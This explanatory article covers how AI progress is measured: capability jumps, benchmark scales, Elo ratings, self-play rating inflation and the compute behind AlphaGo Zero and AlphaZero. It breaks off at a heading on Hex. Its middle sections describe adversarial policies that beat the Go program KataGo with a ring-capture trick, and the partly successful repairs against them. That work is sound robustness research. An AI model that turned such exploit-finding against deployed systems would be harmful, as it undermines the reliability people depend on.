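# How the pace of AI progress is measured and interpreted, from game-playing programs to language models

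## What counts as a jump in an AI system's ability?

A capability jump is a gain in an AI system's measured ability that is large for the time, computing power or effort that went into it. People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about whether a particular gain was a jump. Researchers estimate the pace of AI progress, which is the rate at which systems get better at the tasks people set them, from game ratings, test scores and the length of task a system can finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect, so governments have to choose between acting early on limited evidence and acting late. How hard that choice is depends a good deal on whether progress comes steadily or in jumps.

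### Game programs and language models

Much of the evidence comes from programs that play board games, where every game ends in an undisputed result. The most relevant programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. AlphaZero, which the London laboratory DeepMind built for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a clear example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learns without any human games. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable settings, takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. At the start the settings are random, and so is the play. The program uses the network to search through likely continuations and pick a move, for each side in turn, until the game ends.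 Training then adjusts the settings to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the moves the search explored most. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start from human writing instead. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust it until it predicts how a text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, they refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some of that training uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes it a little like self-play. But language models also do many different tasks, such as drafting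 letters, writing code and answering questions about chemistry, and no natural measure covers them all.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also track training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a system. The largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year.

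A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or compute for the term, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise reserves it for models at or near the state of the art. A model therefore stops being a frontier model when newer ones pull well ahead of it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the combined index of the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) tested both on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A chart of the frontier shows the best result to date, like a chart of the record for the mile, so it can move from one system to another but can never go down.

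### Fast, off-trend, unpredicted

Someone who calls a result a jump may mean that progress is fast, that progress broke from its earlier trend, or that nobody predicted the result. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Whether a result surprises people depends on what they expected as well as on the trend. In 2019, the longest software tasks that AI systems could finish with 80% reliability were ones that take a human expert a few seconds. By 2025 the limit was about half an hour, having doubled roughly every seven months. That growth was fast, but anyone who had extended the trend from its early years would have predicted it. Many people did not, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can describe the steady doubling and also conclude that capabilities were improving faster than many experts anticipated.

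AI Impacts, a research group that studied sudden advances across the history of technology, has a usable definition for departures from trend. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance came, compared with the previous rate of progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the advance came 95 years early.

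This calculation doesn't require progress to be fast. A quantity that rose by 0.1 units a year and then gained 2 units in a single year would be 19 years early, though it might still be moving slowly by other standards. Conversely, if a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once, the people living through it would surely call it sudden, but AI Impacts counts no discontinuity because the new point is back on the old trend line.

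Under this method, a result can also beat the best-guess trend when it should not be surprising. When the data are sparse or noisy, many different lines fit them, so a new point that misses one line is weak evidence of a jump. AI Impacts uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend.

An ability can also appear without being predicted, even while overall performance rises steadily. While language models were steadily improving overall, they were not getting gradually better at adding large numbers as they grew, but they improved sharply at it once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers call such cases emergent abilities and disagree about how unpredictable they are.

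### Against what does one plot the gain?

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion at chess. Chess programs kept improving steadily for the next two decades, using hand-written chess knowledge and a lot of careful tuning. Then AlphaZero, starting from random moves, overtook the 2016 computer champion Stockfish after four hours of training.

AlphaZero's improvement looks extremely steep on a chart whose horizontal axis is hours of one training run. On a chart of the best chess program by calendar date, it is one point at the end of 2017. Whether that point lies above the trend depends on how much stronger the finished program was than Stockfish, not on the four hours of training. A third option is to chart progress against training compute. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games, so four hours comes to 20,000 chip-hours. A single chip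 would have needed more than two years for the games alone. The four hours also exclude the research that produced the method, which DeepMind had developed on Go.

The same language models can appear to show steady progress or steeply diminishing returns, depending on whether their scores are plotted against date or training compute. Suppose that each fivefold increase in compute adds one point on some index, and that compute grows fivefold every year. The index rises in a straight line when plotted against date but nearly flattens when plotted against compute. If the first point takes 4 extra units of compute, the fifth takes 2,500.

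Plotting ability against calendar date also combines several causes of progress, because developers spend more each year and find better methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Such a plot is the right one for predicting what will exist in 2028, but it is a poor way to estimate what a doubled budget would buy, since some of the gain would have come anyway.

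### Scores that rank but do not measure

The vertical axis is harder to interpret because few AI tests have a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. A Celsius thermometer does have equal steps: going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But if one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, though it would be silly to call that pupil 50% better. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses this comparison to argue that AI scores are mostly useful for ranking models and can't show how much better one model is than another.

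On FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard mathematics problems, a rise of 20 percentage points means about 60 more solved problems. A new training method may have made the model much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems may have been similar and required a single technique that the model had been missing. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, points out that the score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers have to check which problems the model solved, and they are then using the benchmark more as a collection of test cases than as a measure of overall ability.

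A hypothetical example shows the effect of the scale. A developer releases one model a year, and each model has ten times the previous model's odds of solving a typical task.

| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points | Odds as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | – | −3 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 0.9 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 8.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 40.9 | 0 |
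| 5 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 8.1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 3 |

The last column goes up by one every year, but the score rises slowly for three years, goes up by 82 points in the next two, and then stops rising. People would be writing about a breakthrough in year five and stalled progress in year seven.

AI Impacts' arithmetic gives three different results for the year-four model, depending on how the earlier scores are treated. On a linear trend, the score had risen by about 4.5 points a year, so the 40.9-point gain came about eight years early. But the early scores curve upward, and AI Impacts leans toward treating such data as exponential. On an exponential trend, the score had been multiplying by about 9.5 a year and should have reached 87%, so the model is behind schedule. On the odds scale, the model is exactly on schedule.

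The table also doesn't support treating the odds as the true scale and the percentages as a distortion. Lewis gives examples in which the important gain comes at opposite ends of the scale. For the controls of an aircraft, going from 99% to 99.9% may be the only gain that counts, while for scientific discovery, going from 0.1% to 1% might already change the world.

The size of a jump depends on the scale used to measure it. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI compared two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, could do tasks that take around three hours. One could call GPT-5's tasks 5,400 times "harder", or say that task length had doubled a little more than twelve times. The final doubling added as many hours as all the earlier growth combined, but it is one of about twelve doublings. Epoch AI's combined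 index is closer to counting doublings. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of task length when the index came out, so a straight line on a chart of the index corresponds to an exponential curve on a chart of task length in hours.

### The logistic curve

The scores in the table trace out a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind most of the measures in this field. It comes to AI from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. The chance of success depends on the gap between the ability of whoever takes the test, θ, and the difficulty of the task, *b*:

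$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The number *a* sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. When *a* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above, 88%, and one unit below, 27%. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change these chances, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

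Game ratings such as Elo treat the opponent's strength as the difficulty. Combined indexes assign a difficulty to each benchmark as a whole. For a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, the difficulty is the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs. In each case researchers fit a curve to the observed successes and failures to estimate the abilities that best explain them. A plain percentage gives every question equal weight. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, the fitted curve also accounts for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

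Near 0% and near 100%, where the curve is flat, models of quite different ability get almost the same score, so the benchmark gives little information about which one is better. Near 100%, this is called saturation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmarks reach it within years or even months. A score that levels off at 97% is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed. Because the curve is steeper in the middle, a rapid rise there is also poor evidence that progress has sped up.

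Converting scores into abilities removes that distortion but requires assuming a particular curve. On the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Those spacings come from the formula, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, and worries more that the ability to answer benchmark questions differs from the ability to do the underlying work.

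One solution is to use units that mean something by themselves. Vaintrob is less worried about task lengths and game ratings for this reason. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to derive a unit from theory by measuring the difficulty of a pattern puzzle in bits, where each extra bit doubles the search that a solver may need. In a first trial on twelve language models, the resulting abilities correlated with Epoch AI's index at 0.76. A natural unit makes it clear what the number means, but hours of human work or bits of search may still not measure what people wanted to know.

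Ability is easiest to measure in games. A chess player's ability is very nearly the same thing as their chance of winning, so a scale built from winning chances comes close to measuring the ability itself.

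## How is strength in a game turned into a number?

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that most chess players use, and researchers have since applied it to game-playing programs and even to chatbots. Each player gets a single number, the Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

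$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so in a game without draws the expected score is the chance of winning. The expected score follows the same logistic curve as before, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. Only the unit differs, with one unit of ability on the earlier scale equal to about 174 Elo points.

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, or roughly three wins for every loss. With a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 91%, or ten wins for every loss. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

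After a game, A's rating changes according to the actual score, *S*<sub>A</sub>:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant *K*, often 16 or 32, sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains 7.7 points for a win and drops 24.3 for a loss. With a 400-point lead, the player gains 2.9 or drops 29.1. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the 200-point favourite wins the predicted 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If the favourite wins more often than that, the gap widens until the prediction is right. Researchers who already have all the games usually skip these updates and calculate the ratings that best fit all the results together.

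### A gain of 100 points

A program that gains 100 points should score 64% against its earlier version, whether that version played like a beginner or a world champion. The gain multiplies the program's odds against any other opponent by about 1.8. Its expected score rises from 9% to 15% against an opponent rated 400 points above the earlier version, and from 91% to 95% against one rated 400 points below it.

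A gain of 100 Elo points doesn't measure how much better the moves became or how much work the improvement took. Elo also treats a 100-point gap as the same advantage at every level, which is partly a choice of formula. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a different formula, used by the European Go Federation. On that scale 100 points correspond to one amateur grade, and the same gap gives the stronger player a bigger advantage at higher ratings. A player rated 1,100 should beat one rated 1,000 about 58% of the time, while a player rated 2,800 should beat one rated 2,700 about 78% of the time. A program that climbed one grade a month would therefore appear to accelerate on an Elo chart.

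Elo also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, then A should score 76% against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in real games the order of the players generally holds, but the gaps don't sum. This matters most for very large gaps, which researchers can rarely check directly. A gap of 1,500 points implies that the stronger player loses about one game in 5,600, so anyone who reports such a gap has almost certainly added up smaller ones.

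### From programs to people

The zero of the rating scale is arbitrary, so a program rated 3,000 in one paper may be as strong as one rated 3,500 in another. Placing programs on a human scale requires games between programs and people, but top professionals don't play thousands of games against every new program.

Wang and colleagues estimated a rating for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals in the world's top 30. They assumed it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. The best player was rated 3,845, so they rated ELF OpenGo at 4,245. A later version of ELF OpenGo was 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was about as strong as that version. They then used matches between KataGo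 networks to link the early one to the newest. The newest network's estimated rating was about 2,738 when it played without looking ahead, the level of a weak professional. When it searched 512 positions before each move, its estimated rating was 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human.

The match with humans is the weak point. A 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%, and using that figure would lower every rating that follows by about 120 points. The record also sets no upper limit on the rating gap, since the gap that best fits a perfect record is infinite. This uncertainty hardly matters for KataGo, because its margin over humans is so large.

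The same method gave a much less clear result for a privately held copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues linked it to humans through weaker Go programs whose amateur grades were known. They got a rating of 3,174, 3,419 or 3,813, depending on the program and setting they started from. The lowest rating would put AlphaZero in the world's top 300, and the highest would put it almost level with the world's best player. This gap is large, since a player rated 3,813 should beat one rated 3,174 more than 97% of the time. The weaker programs were as much as 2,100 points below AlphaZero, and a small error in the assumed shape of the curve grows large over that distance.

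### Why self-play ratings can be inflated

A self-play program can always be tested against its own earlier versions. Leela Zero, an open-source Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, rated each new network only by its results against the previous best one. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that these ratings were known to be inflated, although tests against fixed opponents and much older networks confirmed that Leela Zero was getting stronger.

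Luck explains part of the inflation. Suppose a project adopts a new network only if it wins at least 55% of a 400-game match against the current one. A new network that is no stronger than the current one will pass about one time in forty, and the project will record a gain of at least 35 points. Slightly stronger networks also pass more often when they are lucky, so their gains tend to be overstated too. After a hundred promotions the recorded gain is at least 3,500 points, but part of it is not real. *SAI* (2019) associates the inflation particularly with this kind of promotion rule. A network can also learn to exploit the habits of its immediate predecessors, which may not help much against other opponents.

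The usual remedy is to use more opponents, and more varied ones. The 2019 work on SAI connected about 1,000 networks through 13,000 pairings. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) rated KataGo against ELF OpenGo and a sample of networks from across Leela Zero's history, using about 21,000 games. A larger, more varied pool makes it much harder for a program to gain points by beating one particular opponent. But the ratings still depend on which opponents are in the pool, as *Impartial Games* (2022) notes of its own self-play ratings for the game Nim.

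### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single number can describe strength only if the players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking because its results are non-transitive, meaning that paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. All three options get the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even chance for paper against rock, although paper always wins.

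*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined a cycle that earlier researchers had observed among three real Go programs, in which each program tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on a network that judges positions and the other on a network that proposes moves, and the third was an older program called Zen. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

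| Pairing | Actual wins for the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| V against P | 70% | 41% |
| P against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against V | 60% | 42% |

No way of fitting the ratings can predict all three winners correctly, because V's rating would have to be higher than P's, P's higher than Zen's, and Zen's higher than V's. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two extra numbers that describe its place in the cycle, and this system picked the right favourite every time. They also showed that when every pair has played equally often, the ordinary fitted ratings reproduce each player's total wins, but very different sets of individual results can have the same totals.

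Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If everyone plays everyone equally often, all three have the same rating. Now add nine more copies of B. A gains nine easy opponents and C gains nine hard ones, so A ends up about 218 points above C. Elo now predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, but the real figure is still 30%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn of this kind of inflation. Ratings in a pool made of one program's successive versions can be inflated this way because many of the versions are near-copies. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the ratings of fixed programs moved significantly when the set of opponents changed, and it advises against comparing Elo figures across papers.

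Cycles might disappear among very strong players. Some researchers picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how much room there is for cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper tip. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in chess. If Go is similar, a program as strong as KataGo should be near the upper tip, and a bad player should have essentially no chance against it.

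### How a bad player beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a network solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. When the researchers blocked KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost every game, so they trained a new one against the patched program.

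The new attacker found a stranger weakness. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps KataGo, but not nearly enough to stop the attack. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions in each, and it chose a losing move every time.

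The attacker plays Go so poorly that people who have just learned the game can beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. But if it were rated only on its games against KataGo, its rating would be about 620 points above KataGo's, and so almost 1,900 points above the highest rating any human has reached.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a strong amateur player and learned the trick from the attacker's game records. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo program on the server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero with the same method, and other people have used it against several more programs.

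### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs more thoroughly. They attacked an official KataGo network that had been trained on ring positions for well over a year. They trained another network over nine rounds. In each round, it learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat it. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the usual network design caused the weakness.

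| Repair | Attacker's wins, 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins, 65,536 positions per move | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

All these attackers still win by capturing a ring, with variations in its shape that a human would barely notice. Another attacker beat a KataGo network from December 2023 in a different way, by getting it to give away two stones for no good reason. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

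The repairs helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that had not seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing power. Finding the next attack took about 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop it, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The transformer result is weaker evidence than the others, because its attacker had more training than the program it beat. Still, it makes the old network design an unlikely cause, and the researchers now suspect self-play itself, in which a program's only opponent shares its blind spots and so is unlikely to expose them.

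Ordinary ratings show almost none of this. The network that went through the nine rounds has an estimated rating of 5,017, about 107 points below the original KataGo, even though the original lost nearly every game to the first ring attacker. As the transformer trained, both its rating and its vulnerability to that attacker rose.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes from the attacks that no existing Go program is superhuman. That seems too strong. A professional who doesn't know the attack will lose to KataGo practically every time, and the attacker needed about a million games to find it. Nobody has played a million games against an unchanging copy of a human champion, so we don't know what a similar search would find.

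But a human champion would not make these mistakes. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if, at any point, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. KataGo and the repaired programs all fail, even if the person is an amateur. An amateur could escape the ring attack just by capturing the small group inside the ring while there is still time.

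KataGo is superhuman in that its average result against people playing normal Go is far better than any human's. An Elo rating measures that average, so a rising rating is good evidence that a program is getting better at normal games, but very poor evidence about its worst game or how it will do against someone who has had time to study it.

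## How fast do self-play programs gain strength, and what does more computing power buy?

DeepMind's Go programs are among the best-documented cases of an AI system getting stronger. The first, AlphaGo, learned only partly from self-play. Its developers trained one network to imitate expert moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and improved it by playing it against its own earlier versions. They then trained a second network to predict who would win. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its training loop, which AlphaZero later reused with small changes for chess and shogi.

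### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and produces a set of probabilities, **p**, one for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing). It also produces a number *v* between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player about to move.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. For each move in the tree, the search keeps the network's original probability *P*, the number of times it has tried the move, *N*, and the average value of the positions that followed, *Q*. It makes 1,600 passes through the tree. Each pass starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest value of

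$$Q + k\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

where *N*<sub>total</sub> counts the visits to all the moves available in that position. The first part favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and the constant *k* sets how much weight this gets. When a pass reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path.

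The 1,600 passes take about 0.4 seconds. The program then turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, **π**, so a move that received half the visits gets a probability of one half. The new probabilities are usually much better than the network's own, because the search follows the moves to later positions. For example, the network might give 30% to a move that loses a group of stones five moves later, but the search will mostly stop visiting it.

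For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at each turn, so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the network gave low probabilities. When the game ends, every position in it becomes a training example whose targets are the search's probabilities **π** and the game's result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

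Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce a number called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If the search gives three moves 70%, 20% and 10%, and the network gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, the term is 1.15. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalises large settings, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. Its constant, *c*, is only 0.0001.

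After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next batch of 25,000 games. A better network guides the search to better moves, which become the targets for the next round of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) point out in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round adds only a little strength. AlphaZero dropped the promotion matches and always used its latest network.

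Self-play can work from a random start because even a random game has a real winner. The network can first learn to recognise late-game positions in which one side is clearly ahead. The search can then look for moves that reach those positions, which teaches the network about slightly earlier positions, and so on back towards the opening. It is not obvious that this should work, since the search at first averages meaningless estimates, and Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* calls learning from a random start one of the mindblowing parts of the result.

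### From random moves to a rating of 5,185

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days. After 3 hours it was greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory, and after 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. Silver and colleagues report that its rating rose smoothly throughout. But it learned individual skills in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

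A second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days. The table compares both runs with AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero figures are the final results from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), except for the chess and shogi game counts, which come from the version released a year earlier.

| Run | Time to overtake an earlier program | Total training | Training games | Final match |
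|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | AlphaGo Lee, 36 hours | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | – | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish, 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million | 91.2% wins against Elmo |
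| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Lee, 30 hours | 13 days | – | 61% wins against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

How long a self-play program takes to overtake an earlier program depends heavily on how good the earlier program was. Shogi has about 10<sup>71</sup> possible positions and chess about 10<sup>47</sup>, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), yet AlphaZero passed the best shogi program in half the time it needed to pass the best chess program. Chess programs had been far better than people for years, while shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions.

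The match scores also correspond to very different rating gaps. AlphaZero scored 57% in chess, which equals a lead of about 50 Elo points, while its shogi result equals a lead of about 400. Part of this difference comes from draws, which are common in high-level chess and narrow rating gaps. AlphaZero won the chess match convincingly, but its lead in playing strength was modest.

The Go programs were further apart. DeepMind rated them in a tournament with five seconds per move:

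| Program | Landmark | Elo rating | Chips used to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

TPUs are tensor processing units, the chips that Google designs for neural networks. Where the ratings can be checked directly, they hold up reasonably well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies that it would win 87% of their games, and it won 89%. The link between the ratings and human playing strength is weaker. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because self-play bias would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high, but those matches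 included only a handful of games.

Both network design and more compute contributed to the gains between versions. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. A newer type of network added more than 600 points over the type used in AlphaGo Lee, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points ahead of AlphaGo Lee, so better network design may account for much of the difference.

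### How much calculation fits into three days?

The finished AlphaGo Zero plays on one machine with four TPUs, but its training used more hardware. Silver and colleagues report that 64 graphics chips adjusted the network, but they don't say how many machines generated the games, although generating them took nearly all the computation.

DeepMind needed roughly 6,000 chips to play 4.9 million self-play games in three days. This estimate assumes that an average game lasts about 200 moves and that each search had a four-chip machine to itself, as the finished program does. At 0.4 seconds a move, the games would take more than 12 years if played one after another, so about 1,500 searches had to run at once to finish in three days.

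AlphaZero's figures suggest that one chip per search was enough. In the 2017 version of the AlphaZero paper, 5,000 TPUs played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, or 29 chip-seconds per game. With one chip per search and the reported 0.2 seconds per move, a game would last about 146 moves, which is plausible for Go when the losing side can resign early. AlphaZero made 800 search passes per move and AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 in twice the time, so both searched at the same speed. My best guess for AlphaGo Zero is therefore closer to 1,500 chips than 6,000.

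DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games and, in the final version, 16 second-generation ones to adjust the network. Thirteen days of training for Go came to 1.56 million chip-hours, or 178 years on a single chip. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) compares one of the chips to a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. ELF OpenGo, an independent reproduction of the method, needed 2,000 graphics chips for nine days to produce a program arguably comparable to the smaller AlphaGo Zero.

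Which of AlphaZero's two Go training runs was faster depends on whether training is measured in hours or steps. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and 165,000 training steps in the 2017 run, and after 30 hours and 74,000 steps in the 2018 run. The second run therefore took less than half as many steps but almost four times as many hours. Because both runs used 5,000 chips to generate games, the second also used almost four times as much compute for that task.

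### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Board games take unusually little computing power to simulate. Programs took longer to train on video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which hide part of the map, run in real time and require thousands of decisions per game.

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained for about ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI compared it with people, in a match against the professional team OG and in a public event called OpenAI Arena. The developers also altered the program while it was training, a procedure they called surgery, and later trained a second version called Rerun. Because the ten months included repeated redesigns, they aren't directly comparable with AlphaGo Zero's three days.

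DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained for 44 days on 384 third-generation TPUs. The Register (2019) calculated that renting them at the public price would have cost about $3.2 million. AlphaStar learned from human games and from playing in a league of programs that kept adapting to one another, which helped guard against cycles where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. In online games against people, it reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of rated players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This result differs in kind from AlphaGo Zero's, because a program that ranks above 99.8% of players can still lose to the best ones.

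### What ten times the compute buys in Hex

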